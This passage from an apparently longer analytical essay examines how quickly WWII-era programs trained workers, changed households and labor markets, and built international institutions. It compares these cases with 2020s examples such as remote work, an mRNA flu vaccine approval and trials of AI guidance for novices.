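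Research on mRNA vaccines did continue. That same month, the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, objecting to the vaccine given to the comparison group in its trial. Moderna replied that the agency had earlier accepted the trial's design. The FDA reversed itself within days, according to BioSpace's *Moderna’s flu shot crosses FDA finish line, bouncing back from regulatory roadblock* (2026), and its advisers unanimously supported the vaccine in June, after Makary had left the agency. On August 5, Moderna announced that the FDA had approved the vaccine, the first mRNA vaccine approved for seasonal flu. The approval was based on a trial of more than 40,000 adults, according to The Straits Times' *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026).

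Moderna had released that trial's results in June 2025, about 14 months before the approval. In 2020 the company received an emergency authorization 32 days after announcing that its COVID-19 vaccine worked. A license requires more evidence and a fuller review, so the FDA could not have closed the whole gap, but the time needed for biological processes played no part in the refusal in February.

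## How quickly skilled workers were trained

American shipyards grew from under 200,000 workers in mid-1940 to about 1.7 million at the end of 1943, and most of the newcomers had never built a ship. But an apprentice toolmaker in the 1940s usually trained for four years or more, so a two-year program could not wait for new ones. If skill takes years to acquire, a shortage of skilled people could set a minimum length for any emergency program. Some vaccine makers faced a shortage of this kind in 2020, when they had money and orders but struggled to find experienced managers.

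### Splitting a craft

Wartime shipyards trained workers quickly mainly by dividing skilled work into narrow tasks and teaching each newcomer one of them. A prewar shipyard craftsman had learned to read drawings, mark out plates, cut them and fit them together.

As a made-up example, suppose a craft consists of 20 tasks that each take ten weeks to learn. One person would need 200 weeks, or nearly four years, to learn the whole craft, but 20 people who each learn one task would be ready in ten weeks. This works only if there is enough identical work to keep every specialist busy. The shipyards had enough because they built the same ship over and over.

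A newcomer to welding, for example, could learn to weld flat seams in a few weeks. A welder uses an electric arc to melt the edges of two steel plates so that they join. This is easiest when the seam lies flat below the welder, because the molten metal stays in place. The metal runs down a vertical seam and can drip onto the welder from an overhead one, so those positions take much more practice.

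A ship built plate by plate on the slipway has many vertical and overhead seams, which are harder to weld than flat ones. The Liberty yards assembled large sections on the ground, and cranes could turn a section over so that an overhead seam became a flat one. Novices could then do more of the work. Building ships the old way would have required many more workers with traditional shipbuilding skills.

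Somebody still had to teach the newcomers and notice when a section didn't fit. If only experienced workers can teach, their number limits how fast the workforce can grow. Suppose each of them teaches *n* newcomers at a time, and a newcomer needs *T* months before teaching others. The workforce then doubles every

*D* = *T* × ln 2 / ln(1 + *n*) months.

If each craftsman trains three apprentices over four years, the skilled workforce doubles every two years. If each teacher instead trains nine newcomers in three months, it doubles in less than a month, and a yard would run out of steel or cranes long before it ran out of teachers. Shipyard employment actually doubled about once a year, which is too fast for traditional apprenticeship but far slower than short courses would allow.

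### Training Within Industry

In 1917 the US government wanted ten times as many shipyard workers, so it hired Charles Allen, a vocational instructor, who developed a four-step method of teaching a job. In August 1940, two months after France fell, the government started Training Within Industry (TWI), a program that adapted his method for war contractors.

TWI taught supervisors how to train and manage their own workers. Each of its three main courses took ten hours, in five meetings of up to ten people. The program was free and voluntary, and *Training Within Industry Program*, an official description, says TWI's staff had no authority to enter a plant without management's cooperation.

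The Job Instruction course taught supervisors how to train new workers. Before teaching a job, the supervisor listed its steps and the key points for each one. The supervisor then put the learner at ease, demonstrated and explained the job, had the learner do it and explain it back, and checked on the learner less and less often. In the first meeting, the trainer asked someone to tie an electrician's knot after only hearing how, then had someone try after only watching. These attempts usually failed, so the group could see why telling or showing alone was not enough.

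Job Methods taught supervisors to improve the work itself. They wrote down every detail of a job and asked why it was necessary and who should do it, where and when. They then looked for details to eliminate, combine, rearrange or simplify. Job Relations taught them to deal with disputes by getting the facts, weighing them, acting and checking the result. A separate 40-hour course, Program Development, showed training directors how to plan training for a whole plant.

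By the end of the war TWI had trained 1,750,650 people, mostly supervisors and managers, with a staff that never exceeded 415. It could reach so many because it trained trainers. Its staff certified instructors ten at a time in 50-hour courses, and the instructors then went from plant to plant. Most were businesspeople on loan from their employers. If ten new instructors each taught ten groups of ten, one 50-hour course would reach 1,000 supervisors, who could use the method to train every worker they hired.

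Only 8 percent of the firms that eventually received training from the Training Within Industry (TWI) program had any before 1943, and economic mobilization peaked in November 1943. TWI therefore can't explain much of the early growth in war production, although plants were using similar methods without it.

### Did the training work?

TWI's own reports describe large gains, such as an electrical manufacturer whose defective products fell by half within a month of Job Instruction, but an agency will naturally publicize its best cases. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022), published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, provides better evidence because it covers all 11,575 firms that applied.

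TWI wanted to give all three courses to every firm that applied, but it had too few instructors and trained only 6,056 of them. To save time, it taught each instructor a single course. Instructors usually taught that course in one small area during one of ten application periods, then returned to their old jobs. Whether and when a firm received a course therefore depended largely on which instructors its area happened to have.

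In a 2021 draft, Bianchi and Giorcelli compared trained firms with untrained firms in the same county and industry that had applied on the same date, and followed both groups from five years before the training to ten years after. Sales and productivity had followed the same trends in both groups before the training, and a firm's size or sales did not predict whether it would be trained. This makes it unlikely that TWI simply picked firms that were about to do well.

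Trained firms had sales 5.3 percent higher than untrained firms within a year, 21.7 percent higher after eight years and 16 percent after ten. Their productivity advantage grew from 6 percent to 27 percent over the ten years, even though many of the trained managers left after the war. The Job Relations training had the largest effects. Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in a comment of the same title, reproduced the main results and found they held up under other statistical methods.

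This is strong evidence that a ten-hour course can improve a firm for years, but much weaker evidence that TWI made mobilization faster. The gain in the first year was only 5 or 6 percent, while aircraft output more than doubled between 1941 and 1942. The true effect may have been somewhat larger, since the suppliers and customers of trained firms also improved, and some untrained applicants may have been among them.

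The study also doesn't measure how quickly new workers learned their jobs. Historians could try to find out from other records that Bianchi and Giorcelli digitized. From December 1942, firms that lost workers to the draft had to propose replacements and estimate how long each would take to become fully productive. If these estimates fell after a firm took Job Instruction, and did not fall at untrained firms, the course probably shortened training. Employers had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted to keep their workers, but this was true of both groups of firms.

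### Engineers, pilots and physicians

The government also paid more than 200 colleges to teach college-level short courses in engineering, science and management. From late 1940 to 1945, about 1.8 million people took them for free. Many students already had jobs and came in the evenings to learn a particular subject, such as technical drawing, radio or inspection. They did not become engineers in a few months. In 1943, the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright sent several hundred women to universities for ten months to train as engineering aides. The aides took over drafting, testing and calculation, which gave experienced engineers more time for design.

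Some jobs are much harder to split. The Army could train a bomber's gunner in about six weeks because somebody else flew the plane. But a pilot has to navigate, watch the instruments and control the aircraft at the same time. The Army's flying course, which took about a year before the war, was cut to 27 weeks in 1942. But with ground school beforehand and practice in combat aircraft afterward, training a pilot still took more than a year.

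| Job | Usual training before the war | Wartime training | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyard welder | About four years for an all-round craft | A few weeks for flat seams | The job became much narrower |
| Army combat pilot | About a year of flying courses, then service in a squadron | More than a year, including combat training | Flying courses became shorter |
| Physician | 45 months of medical school and a one-year internship | 36 months and a nine-month internship | Schools dropped the summer breaks |

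Medical schools shortened training by teaching through the summer, without cutting much of what they taught. Four nine-month academic years with three summer breaks between them take 45 months, while teaching year-round takes 36. This saved only 20 percent of the time, and the schools could not repeat the saving because no summer breaks were left to cut.

Germany cut pilot training further because it was short of fuel and instructors, not because it had found a better way to teach. By 1944, new German fighter pilots were going into combat with roughly a third as many flying hours as American ones, and they died in great numbers. They were also outnumbered, so their losses don't show exactly how much training a pilot needs. The US Army lengthened its own flying course again in 1944, when it needed new pilots less urgently.

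### Training and reallocation

Mobilization needed toolmakers, designers and managers from the beginning, and no short course could train them. Toolmakers make the dies, molds and fixtures that let less skilled people turn out identical parts, so plants that relied on novices needed more of this work than before. The publication list in the War Manpower Commission's January 1943 edition of *More Production Through Training*, TWI's first bulletin, has separate entries for a bulletin on breaking in new workers and one on developing "all-round skilled craftsmen" through apprenticeship.

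Most of these people came from other work. Ford could make the dies for Willow Run because it already employed toolmakers to prepare new car models. Clay Bedford, who ran Henry Kaiser's shipyards in Richmond, had built dams. General Groves had overseen construction of the Pentagon before he took over the Manhattan Project. TWI borrowed its instructors, and *More Production Through Training* advised plants to check what talent they already had before hiring.

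A country can move experts into war work almost immediately, but this doesn't increase the number of experts it has. Suppose a country has 100,000 toolmakers, of whom 10,000 work in war plants. A year later war plants employ 60,000, six times as many, but the country has trained only 5,000 new toolmakers, an increase of 5 percent. A forecaster who expected another sixfold increase the next year would be predicting 360,000 toolmakers in war plants, when the whole country has only 105,000.

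Narrow training supports the view that delay is a choice, because it shows that many jobs seemed to require experience only because of how employers had organized the work. The toolmakers support the view that some limits remain, at least for a program that needs more experts than the country has. Whether AI could remove that limit depends on whether it could supply expertise as needed, so that programs would not have to wait for people to acquire it.

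### Could live guidance replace experience?

The AI 2027 forecast assumes that AIs could watch factory workers through phone cameras and tell them what to do. Researchers have begun to test whether AI can help people do physical work, and the results are mixed.

The largest trial found no evidence that an AI chatbot can quickly turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, 5.2 percent of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, and those who succeeded tended to do so sooner.

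So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of completing all the tasks is the product of the chances for each. With a 40 percent chance at each of three tasks, about 6 percent of people would complete them all, and one or two lucky participants could change the result.

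Bad advice was part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's notebooks for one task and found that only 29 of the 77 participants had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Better advice might have helped many of the others, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. But 17 of the 29 still failed, so correct advice on those two choices was not enough.

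The participants also had to know when to ask for help. A system that monitors the work can warn them of mistakes they haven't noticed. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a cleanroom where researchers make tiny devices. It tracks the user's actions through a headset, compares each one with recordings of experts, and can point out errors such as setting a machine to 100 watts instead of 50. Novices with the headset performed about as well as experts on several set procedures, while those with only a manual often failed to finish. An independent test would be more convincing, because Lin and colleagues tested their own system and some of them work for a technology company.

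Nurses have achieved similar results with heart scans. Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, gave eight nurses half a day of training, practice on up to nine patients each, and software that showed them how to move the probe. Doctors could judge the four main measures in all 240 of the nurses' scans and all of the experts', but they could judge the size of one large vein in only 78 percent of the nurses' scans, compared with 98 percent of the experts'. No nurses worked without the software, so the trial doesn't show how much of their success was due to it. The software's maker employed some of the researchers.

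Other ultrasound software has not helped beginners. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026) found that software improved the heart images taken by experienced users but not those taken by novices. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit* reports a similar result for abdominal scans, using software that labeled organs and graded the image. Beginners may need to be told which way to move the probe more than they need a grade.

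The timing of warnings seems to matter too. In an assembly experiment in *TanCRAFT* (2026), people made an average of 4.9 mistakes without help, about two when a system warned them after a mistake, and 0.9 when it tried to warn them beforehand. But *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) found no effect on speed or failed stages, though it had only eight participants.

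People may also keep some of what they learn. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), people succeeded in 70 percent of first attempts at physical tasks with AI guidance and 20 percent without it. After a guided first attempt, they succeeded on their own two-thirds of the time. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of four small trials in simulated surgery, found that students taught by AI scored slightly higher than those taught by human experts, but it rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

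Almost all these tasks had a known correct procedure, as flat welding did. The results suggest that live guidance could make wartime-style training faster, and perhaps let each novice handle more than one narrow task. They are much weaker evidence about toolmaking, where experience matters most when the drawing is wrong or the metal behaves unexpectedly.

In a better test, novices would make working dies from drawings over several months. Researchers would randomly assign each novice a manual, an AI that watches and advises, or a human toolmaker who does the same. Experienced toolmakers would do the same jobs for comparison. The jobs would include unannounced faults, such as a worn cutter or a mistake in the drawing, and inspectors would judge the dies without knowing who made them.

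If novices matched the toolmakers with human guidance but not with AI guidance, the AI would need improving. If they failed with both, they would probably need practice that no adviser could give them. Researchers could then remove the guidance to see what the novices had learned. Such a trial would be affordable, since METR (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, but the laboratory trial took four people more than a year. The AI models would be out of date by the time the results came out, though the results from novices with human advisers would still apply.

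## How quickly households and labor markets changed

Between 1940 and 1945, millions of Americans changed jobs, moved house and accepted limits on what they could buy, and most of this took months rather than years. A shipyard could teach a newcomer to weld in a few weeks, but it first had to recruit that person, who often needed housing near the yard. The speed of these changes is evidence against forecasts in which industry changes quickly while daily life stays much the same. The period after 1945 supports those forecasts better, because many people went back to their old lives.

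### The American record

About 15 percent of American workers were unemployed in 1940 and a little over 1 percent in 1944. The American Prospect puts the number of new military and civilian jobs at 17 million.

*Shocking Labor Supply* (Goldin and Olivetti, 2013) reports that the female labor force grew from 14 million to more than 21 million, though this somewhat overstates the change because it compares a January low with a July high. *Women, War and Wages* (Acemoglu, Autor and Lyle, 2002) reports that 28 percent of women over 15 were in the labor force in 1940 and more than 34 percent in 1945. The kind of work women did changed more, with the share of working women employed in manufacturing rising from 21 percent in 1940 to 34 percent by March 1944.

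By March 1945, about 15 million civilians were living in a different county than at the time of Pearl Harbor, half of them in a different state. Nearly all had moved by choice, unlike the Japanese Americans whom the government removed from the West Coast. Americans also move often in peacetime, and about 6 percent changed counties every year in the late 1940s. Wartime migration was more unusual in how many people went to the same few places. Beaumont, Texas, for example, had 2,800 shipyard workers in 1941 and 29,600 in 1943.

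### What governments ordered

The US government began rationing tires within a month of Pearl Harbor. It announced sugar rationing in January 1942 and started it in May, after schoolteachers had spent four days registering the population and handing out ration books. By the spring of 1943 it was also rationing gasoline, coffee, shoes, canned food, meat and butter.

Income tax reached most households almost as quickly. About 4 million people owed it in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945. Taxpayers had been paying each year's tax in installments the following year, which was hard for workers who had never owed any and had not saved for it. In June 1943 Congress required employers to withhold the tax from wages, starting July 1. Employers could start within three weeks because they had been deducting Social Security contributions since 1937 and a smaller wartime tax since January. Congress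 also canceled most of one year's tax so people would not have to pay for two years at once.

In the first three days of September 1939, British officials moved about 1.5 million people, most of them children, out of the cities they expected Germany to bomb. Parents could refuse to send their children, but rural households had to take in evacuees. Parliament waited until December 1941, more than two years into the war, to make unmarried women in their twenties liable to conscription. They could choose between the women's services, civil defense and war industry. The number of British women in work or uniform rose from about 5 million in 1939 to more than 7 million in 1943.

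### What drew women into war jobs

The United States never drafted women, so it had to attract them to jobs. Higher pay alone doesn't explain the increase in their employment. Goldin and Olivetti cite an estimate that women's real wages after tax fell by 4 percent between 1940 and 1944 because taxes rose steeply. But that average doesn't show how much a woman could gain by changing jobs. When an ordnance plant in St. Louis cut its workforce in 1943, many of the women it dismissed went from earning 85 or 90 cents an hour to about half that.

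Many women wanted work in 1940 but couldn't get it, because unemployment was high and some employers had "marriage bars", rules against employing married women. War contracts created openings. Women's employment grew most where the government placed the most contracts. Contracts account for about 30 percent of the variation between areas, while the share of local men in uniform accounts for almost none. Goldin and Olivetti note that women whose husbands were away were twice as likely to work as others their age, but they made up less than 8 percent of working women in early 1944.

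The government also appealed to patriotism with posters and recruiting drives. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the economist Casey Mulligan concluded that motives other than money drove the growth in wartime work. Because his argument relies on the fall in after-tax wages, it is hard to separate patriotism from the simpler possibility that women took jobs they would have accepted at the same pay in 1940.

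From 1942 the government funded child care centers for working mothers under the Lanham Act, which paid for public facilities in crowded defense areas. Parents paid around 50 cents a day. The number of children in the centers peaked at about 130,000 in July 1944. Even if every child had a different mother, those mothers would equal less than 2 percent of the 7 million women who joined the labor force, so the centers can't explain much of the national increase.

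The federally funded wartime child care centers may have mattered to the families who used them. The economist Chris Herbst compared mothers of children young enough to attend with women who had no children that age, before and after the program, in states that spent more and states that spent less. He found that mothers' employment rose substantially. Children who were the right age in high-spending states also did better at work as adults, especially those from poorer backgrounds. States chose how much to apply for, so their spending may partly reflect how many mothers already wanted jobs. Federal funding ended in early 1946.

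### Did the war change women's work for good?

In May 1947, 31.5 percent of women aged 14 and over were in the labor force, well below the wartime peak but above the 27.6 percent recorded in 1940. Women's participation had already been rising for decades, so some of the increase since 1940 would have happened without a war.

In *The Role of World War II in the Rise of Women's Employment*, Goldin (1991) used 1944 and 1951 surveys of women's work histories. Half of the married women employed in 1950 had already been working in 1940. Of those who started during the decade, more than half started after the war. Most women who had started during the war left work between 1944 and 1950. Goldin concluded that the war's direct effect on women's employment was modest.

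Acemoglu and colleagues found a larger effect by comparing states. The share of eligible men who served ranged from 41 to 54 percent, partly because draft boards exempted farmers. In 1940, women worked about the same amount in all states. By 1950, they worked about one week more per year in a state where the share of men serving had been ten percentage points higher.

Goldin and Olivetti later used the same differences between states in men's military service and found a lasting effect almost entirely among women who had finished high school. The typical gap in service rates between high and low states was 6.8 percentage points. With a gap of that size, educated women who had been married without children during the war worked 2.9 more weeks in 1950 in the state with more men away, an increase of 28 percent. The effect was still there in 1960. Goldin and Olivetti think it lasted among educated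 women because of the jobs these women took. Nearly 80 percent of the educated women who started work during the war were in white-collar jobs in 1944, while about 75 percent of the less educated were in blue-collar jobs, mostly in factories, where employers did not want to keep them.

Wartime employment records cast doubt on the comparison between states with high and low draft rates. A state's draft rate does not predict how many women worked in war industries in 1944, or how many found clerical and sales jobs through public employment offices. Both numbers should have been higher where more men had left if the draft drew women into work. Areas where women's war employment had grown one standard deviation more than average had women's labor force participation only about 0.3 percentage points higher in 1950.

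Some of the disagreement comes from a change in the census. In 1940 it asked for full-time equivalent weeks, but in 1950 it counted any week in which a person did some work. A woman who worked two days out of five all year would have reported about 21 weeks in 1940 and 52 in 1950, even though she worked the same amount. This could produce a false increase in weeks worked in states with many part-time workers. It can't be the whole explanation, because hours worked also rose somewhat more where more men had served, and the census measured hours the same way in both years.

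Goldin and Olivetti's result is harder to dismiss because they also find higher labor force participation among educated women. But if the draft did not bring women into offices during the war, it isn't clear why it would have kept them there afterward. There is much stronger evidence that the war had little effect on women's overall participation.

### Why women left war jobs

Many women did not choose to leave their wartime jobs. The Labor Department's Women's Bureau surveyed women in ten centers of war production, and about three in four said they wanted to keep working after the war. The factories then closed or cut back. Employment in ordnance plants fell from 1.36 million in March 1945 to 250,000 by September.

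Returning soldiers had first claim on many of the remaining jobs. The 1940 draft law let a veteran demand his old job back if he applied within 40 days of discharge, and the Cato Institute estimates that about 4 million men had this right. Public employment offices also favored veterans. Some women would have left work anyway to marry or have children, but more than 660,000 women applied for jobs through these offices in the first three months of 1946.

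The jobs open to women were much worse than the ones they had held. In October 1945, women made up 60 to 77 percent of people claiming unemployment benefits in Atlanta, Trenton and Columbus, Ohio. Claimants had to be looking for work and could not have quit their last job. Between 60 and 81 percent of the openings at the local employment offices were for men only, and those available to women paid about half what the claimants had been earning.

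Behavior changed faster than norms. In 1938, Gallup found that only about a fifth of Americans approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The share was about the same in 1945, even though millions of wives were working. By the early 1970s, more than 60 percent approved. People seem to have accepted women's factory work as a wartime exception without changing their minds about marriage. Some rules did change, and marriage bars mostly disappeared during the 1940s.

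France lost many soldiers in the First World War. *The Missing Men. World War I and Female Labor Force Participation* compares areas with different death rates and finds that more women worked throughout the 1920s and 1930s in areas where more men had died. Widows and single women took jobs mainly because they needed the income, rather than because employers needed to replace the men, and they kept working because they still needed it.

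### Executive Order 8802

Black workers at first gained little from rearmament. At the start of the war, 51 percent of war manufacturers said they did not and would not employ them (Aizer, Boone and colleagues, 2020, *Discrimination and Racial Disparities in Labor Market Outcomes*). The labor leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to bring 100,000 people to Washington to protest. *The March on Washington Movement, the Fair Employment Practices Committee* recounts that President Roosevelt resisted, then gave in a week before the march. In June 1941 he issued Executive Order 8802, which banned discrimination in defense industries and the federal government. The order required a nondiscrimination clause in every new defense contract and set up a committee to hear complaints.

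The Fair Employment Practice Committee could embarrass a company but had little power to punish one. Its *Final Report* (1947) says the committee settled nearly 5,000 cases, mostly by quiet negotiation, and that a quarter of its cases came from the government. White workers sometimes resisted, and in 1944 a strike over the promotion of eight Black streetcar workers stopped public transportation in Philadelphia for five days, until the government sent 8,000 soldiers.

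Black workers held about 3 percent of war jobs in early 1942 and about 8 percent by late 1944. Executive Order 8802, which banned discrimination in defense work, probably helped. Aizer and colleagues report that Collins (2001), in *Race, Roosevelt, and Wartime Production*, found that Black workers' share of defense jobs rose more where the Fair Employment Practice Committee was more active. But they think the labor shortage mattered more, because they find similar gains in the South, where the order was hardly enforceable, and larger gains where labor was scarcest. Employers who had no one else to hire may have learned that their prejudices about Black workers were wrong.

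Sources disagree sharply about whether these gains lasted. The Fair Employment Practice Committee wrote in June 1946 that they were disappearing. Black workers had found their best jobs in shipbuilding, aircraft and ammunition, which were shrinking, and had too little seniority to be safe from layoffs in other industries. Aizer and colleagues used census data up to 1970 to compare cities that received more war contracts with cities that received fewer. They found that Black men in the cities with more contracts moved into skilled jobs and earned more, and that most of this advantage lasted until at least 1970. They found no such effect for women of either race.

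The two accounts cover different periods, and many men who lost war jobs in 1945 may have found other skilled work by 1950. The committee was also asking Congress for a permanent law, so it had a reason to stress the losses. Congress let the committee close, but several states passed their own fair employment laws. In *The Labor Market Impact of State-Level Fair Employment Laws, 1940-1960*, Collins (2001) found that the laws from the 1940s generally had larger effects than those from the 1950s.

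More than 700,000 Black Americans crossed state lines during the war, mostly leaving the South. White migrants began going home in 1943, while Black migrants, who had less reason to go back, kept arriving in northern and western cities.

### Narrower wage gaps

In 1940 a man at the 90th percentile of the wage distribution earned about 4.3 times as much as a man at the 10th, and by 1950 the ratio had fallen to about 2.9. These ratios come from the log differences of 1.45 and 1.06 in *The Great Compression* (1992) (e^1.45 ≈ 4.3 and e^1.06 ≈ 2.9).

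The National War Labor Board, which controlled wages during the war, allowed larger raises for the lowest paid. In an earlier version of *The Great Compression* (1991), Goldin and Margo attribute some of the narrowing of the wage gap to the war and the board, and much of it to rising demand for unskilled workers while the number of educated workers was growing quickly. They say the same forces kept the gap narrow for decades after the controls ended. The board may therefore have quickly brought about a change that the labor market then sustained. Censuses taken ten years apart can't show how much of the narrowing happened during the war, and *Top Earners and the Great Compression* (2024) still treats its causes and pace as open questions.

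### The move to remote work

In the spring of 2020, office workers changed their routines as suddenly as households had in wartime. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked about 7 percent of paid days from home in 2019 and just over 60 percent in May 2020. The government's survey for that month gives a lower figure, 35 percent of workers, but it counted only those teleworking because of the pandemic. By 2023 the share of paid days worked from home had settled at a little over a quarter, about four times the 2019 level.

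Unlike women's factory work, remote work became more respectable as people tried it. Most respondents to Barrero, Bloom and Davis's survey said that it had gone better than they expected and that people they knew had a higher opinion of it than before. But the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that only 37 percent of American jobs could be done entirely at home.

| Change | Decision time | Build time | Scale-up time |
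|---|---|---|---|
| British evacuation | about 2 months (May to July 1938) | about 13 months (to September 1, 1939) | 3 days |
| US sugar rationing | 7 weeks (Pearl Harbor to January 1942) | about 14 weeks (to May 1942) | about a week |
| US tax withholding | 18 months (Pearl Harbor to June 1943) | 3 weeks (to July 1943) | one pay period |
| US remote work | about 8 weeks (first case to mid-March 2020) | a few days | about 2 months (to May 2020) |

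The evacuation's decision time includes only the time the committee spent drawing up the plan. All four changes reached most of the people they affected within about two months of starting, while the bomber, ship and rubber programs took a year or more to scale up. Households could move this fast because Britain already had the trains, American employers already had payroll offices, and most office workers already had a computer and an internet connection.

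### When people keep the change

Remote work lasted partly because the hardest part was starting. Suppose a new arrangement costs *F* to set up and is then worth *b* a year more than the old one. A firm that looks *T* years ahead will switch voluntarily only if

*b* × *T* > *F*.

If setting up remote work costs $3,000 per employee and then gains the firm $500 a year, a firm that looks three years ahead won't do it. Once an emergency has forced the firm to spend the $3,000, it will keep the arrangement as long as the yearly gain is above zero. Emergencies can therefore produce lasting change where people would be better off with a new arrangement but had too little reason to set it up. Tax withholding is similar, since employers had already set it up and workers no longer had to save for a large tax bill.

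For rationing, *b* was negative for most households. They put up with rationing because of the war, and the US government ended gasoline rationing the day after Japan's surrender was announced. Women's factory jobs don't fit either pattern. Many of the women would have gained by staying, but employers, unions and returning veterans had more say than they did over who kept the jobs.

People may also stop making a sacrifice before the emergency is over if the danger no longer seems real. More than half of Britain's evacuees had gone home by January 1940 because the bombers had not come. When heavy bombing began that September, many of them left the cities again.

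## How quickly states built international institutions

Between 1943 and 1949, the wartime allies founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and several other institutions, most of which survived for decades. They moved quickly even though every state could refuse to join. That need for consent ought to make international agreements slower than domestic programs such as sugar rationing, which a government can impose within months.

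| Institution | Early draft | Signature | In force | Draft to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNRRA (relief for liberated countries) | June 1943 | November 1943 | On signature | 5 months |
| Bretton Woods (Monetary Fund and World Bank) | April 1942 | July 1944 | December 1945 | 44 months |
| Chicago Convention (civil aviation) | March 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 | 37 months |
| United Nations | October 1944 | June 1945 | October 1945 | 12 months |
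| Nuremberg tribunal | May 1945 | August 1945 | On signature | 3 months |
| GATT (tariffs and trade) | December 1945 | October 1947 | January 1948, provisionally | 25 months |
| NATO | April 1948 | April 1949 | August 1949 | 16 months |

The starting dates are debatable, because American officials were already planning the United Nations in 1942 and the Allies promised in November 1943 to punish German war criminals.

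The two fastest agreements took effect on signature because governments did not wait for their legislatures to ratify them. Roosevelt handled UNRRA, the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, as an executive agreement instead of a treaty, which would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress still had to fund it, and did so in March 1944. The Chicago Convention took 28 months to come into force because enough countries had to ratify it first, but a provisional organization did much of its work from mid-1945.

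### Three weeks at Bretton Woods

In July 1944, 730 delegates by the World Bank's count, from 44 governments, met for three weeks in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. They agreed on charters for the International Monetary Fund, which would keep exchange rates stable and lend to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which would help pay for reconstruction.

The Bretton Woods delegates could finish in three weeks because a few officials had already done most of the work. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury outlined what became the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in a memorandum of December 30, 1941. The British economist John Maynard Keynes was preparing a rival plan, begun as a response to German proposals for postwar Europe. *The Bretton Woods Debates* (Mikesell, 1994) is a memoir of the negotiations by a Treasury economist who took part in them. By October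 1943 the two governments had four main disagreements left, and they resolved three of them before publishing a joint statement on April 21, 1944.

| Question | When governments settled it |
|---|---|
| How much gold each member pays into the Fund | Before the joint statement of April 1944 |
| Whether the World Bank should hold most of its capital as a guarantee | Largely at a meeting in Atlantic City, June 1944 |
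| Each country's quota | Bretton Woods, July 1944 |
| What the Fund charges borrowers | Bretton Woods, July 1944 |
| Where the two institutions have their offices | Savannah, Georgia, March 1946 |
| When the Fund can refuse to lend to a member | Left unclear in the charter |

Quotas were the hardest question at the conference, because they determined how much a country paid in, how much it could borrow and how many votes it had. White had a quota formula but told Mikesell not to reveal it. When delegates asked how the Treasury had reached its figures, Mikesell gave what he calls a "rambling twenty-minute seminar" that left the formula out. The head of the French delegation was furious that France ranked below China, which Roosevelt had promised fourth place. The Soviet Union refused to pay its full share of the World Bank's capital, so the United States, Canada and China increased theirs.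 On the last day the Soviet Union accepted the full amount, but it never joined the Bank.

The Council on Foreign Relations gives the conference more credit, saying that two years of talks had left many of the most important issues unsettled. Mikesell's account partly supports this. Keynes wanted members to be able to borrow without conditions, the Americans disagreed, and the delegates never fully resolved the dispute. Vague wording saved time and made the agreement easier to sell. Keynes told the House of Lords that the system was the exact opposite of the gold standard, while White told Congress that it was consistent with a modern form of it.

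Congress approved U.S. membership in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in July 1945. The British Parliament approved membership in December, after the United States had agreed to lend Britain $3.75 billion. The charters took effect on December 27, when countries with at least 65 percent of the quotas had signed. Because the threshold was based on quotas, no small country could delay them.

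Decision time for the International Monetary Fund was four years, counting from White's outline, and the three-week Bretton Woods conference took up less than 2 percent of it. Build time was another 14 months, ending when the Fund opened in March 1947. Scale-up took almost 12 more years, if it ended when the main Western European currencies became convertible for trade in December 1958. The Fund had been designed for a world in which countries could trade freely in each other's currencies, and postwar Europe had too few dollars for that.

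### Why agreement came quickly

American power shortened the bargaining. The United States supplied nearly a third of the Fund's resources, and Britain could not pay for its recovery without American help. Most other industrial countries were represented by governments in exile, which had little influence. Mikesell says that by the time of the Savannah meeting, American officials had made the basic decisions in Washington and then had the other countries adopt them.

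Small groups also wrote the first drafts. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drew up the plan for the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in the late summer and autumn of 1944. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the voting rules at Yalta the following February. Fifty countries then spent two months in San Francisco negotiating the final text. Many objected to letting the five permanent members of the Security Council veto its decisions, but the great powers would not join without the veto.

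The Nuremberg tribunal needed the agreement of only four governments, because those four occupied Germany and held nearly all the defendants. Their lawyers met in London for six weeks in the summer of 1945 and had to combine Anglo-American trial procedure with French and Soviet practice. The trial opened on November 20, little more than three months after the four governments signed their agreement.

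The governments were already allies, and they remembered how the League of Nations had failed. A commission had drafted its covenant in eleven days in February 1919, but the US Senate refused to let the country join. Roosevelt therefore put senators from both parties in the US delegation to San Francisco, and the Senate approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2. Economic officials had also learned from the years between the wars. Federal Reserve History describes how governments in that period competed to devalue their currencies and restricted trade, which made the Depression worse.

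### The trade organization Congress never approved

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was supposed to be temporary. The governments that negotiated it in 1947 were also negotiating the charter of an International Trade Organization, which would have absorbed it. President Truman could put GATT into effect under tariff-cutting powers that Congress had already given him, but the new organization needed congressional approval.

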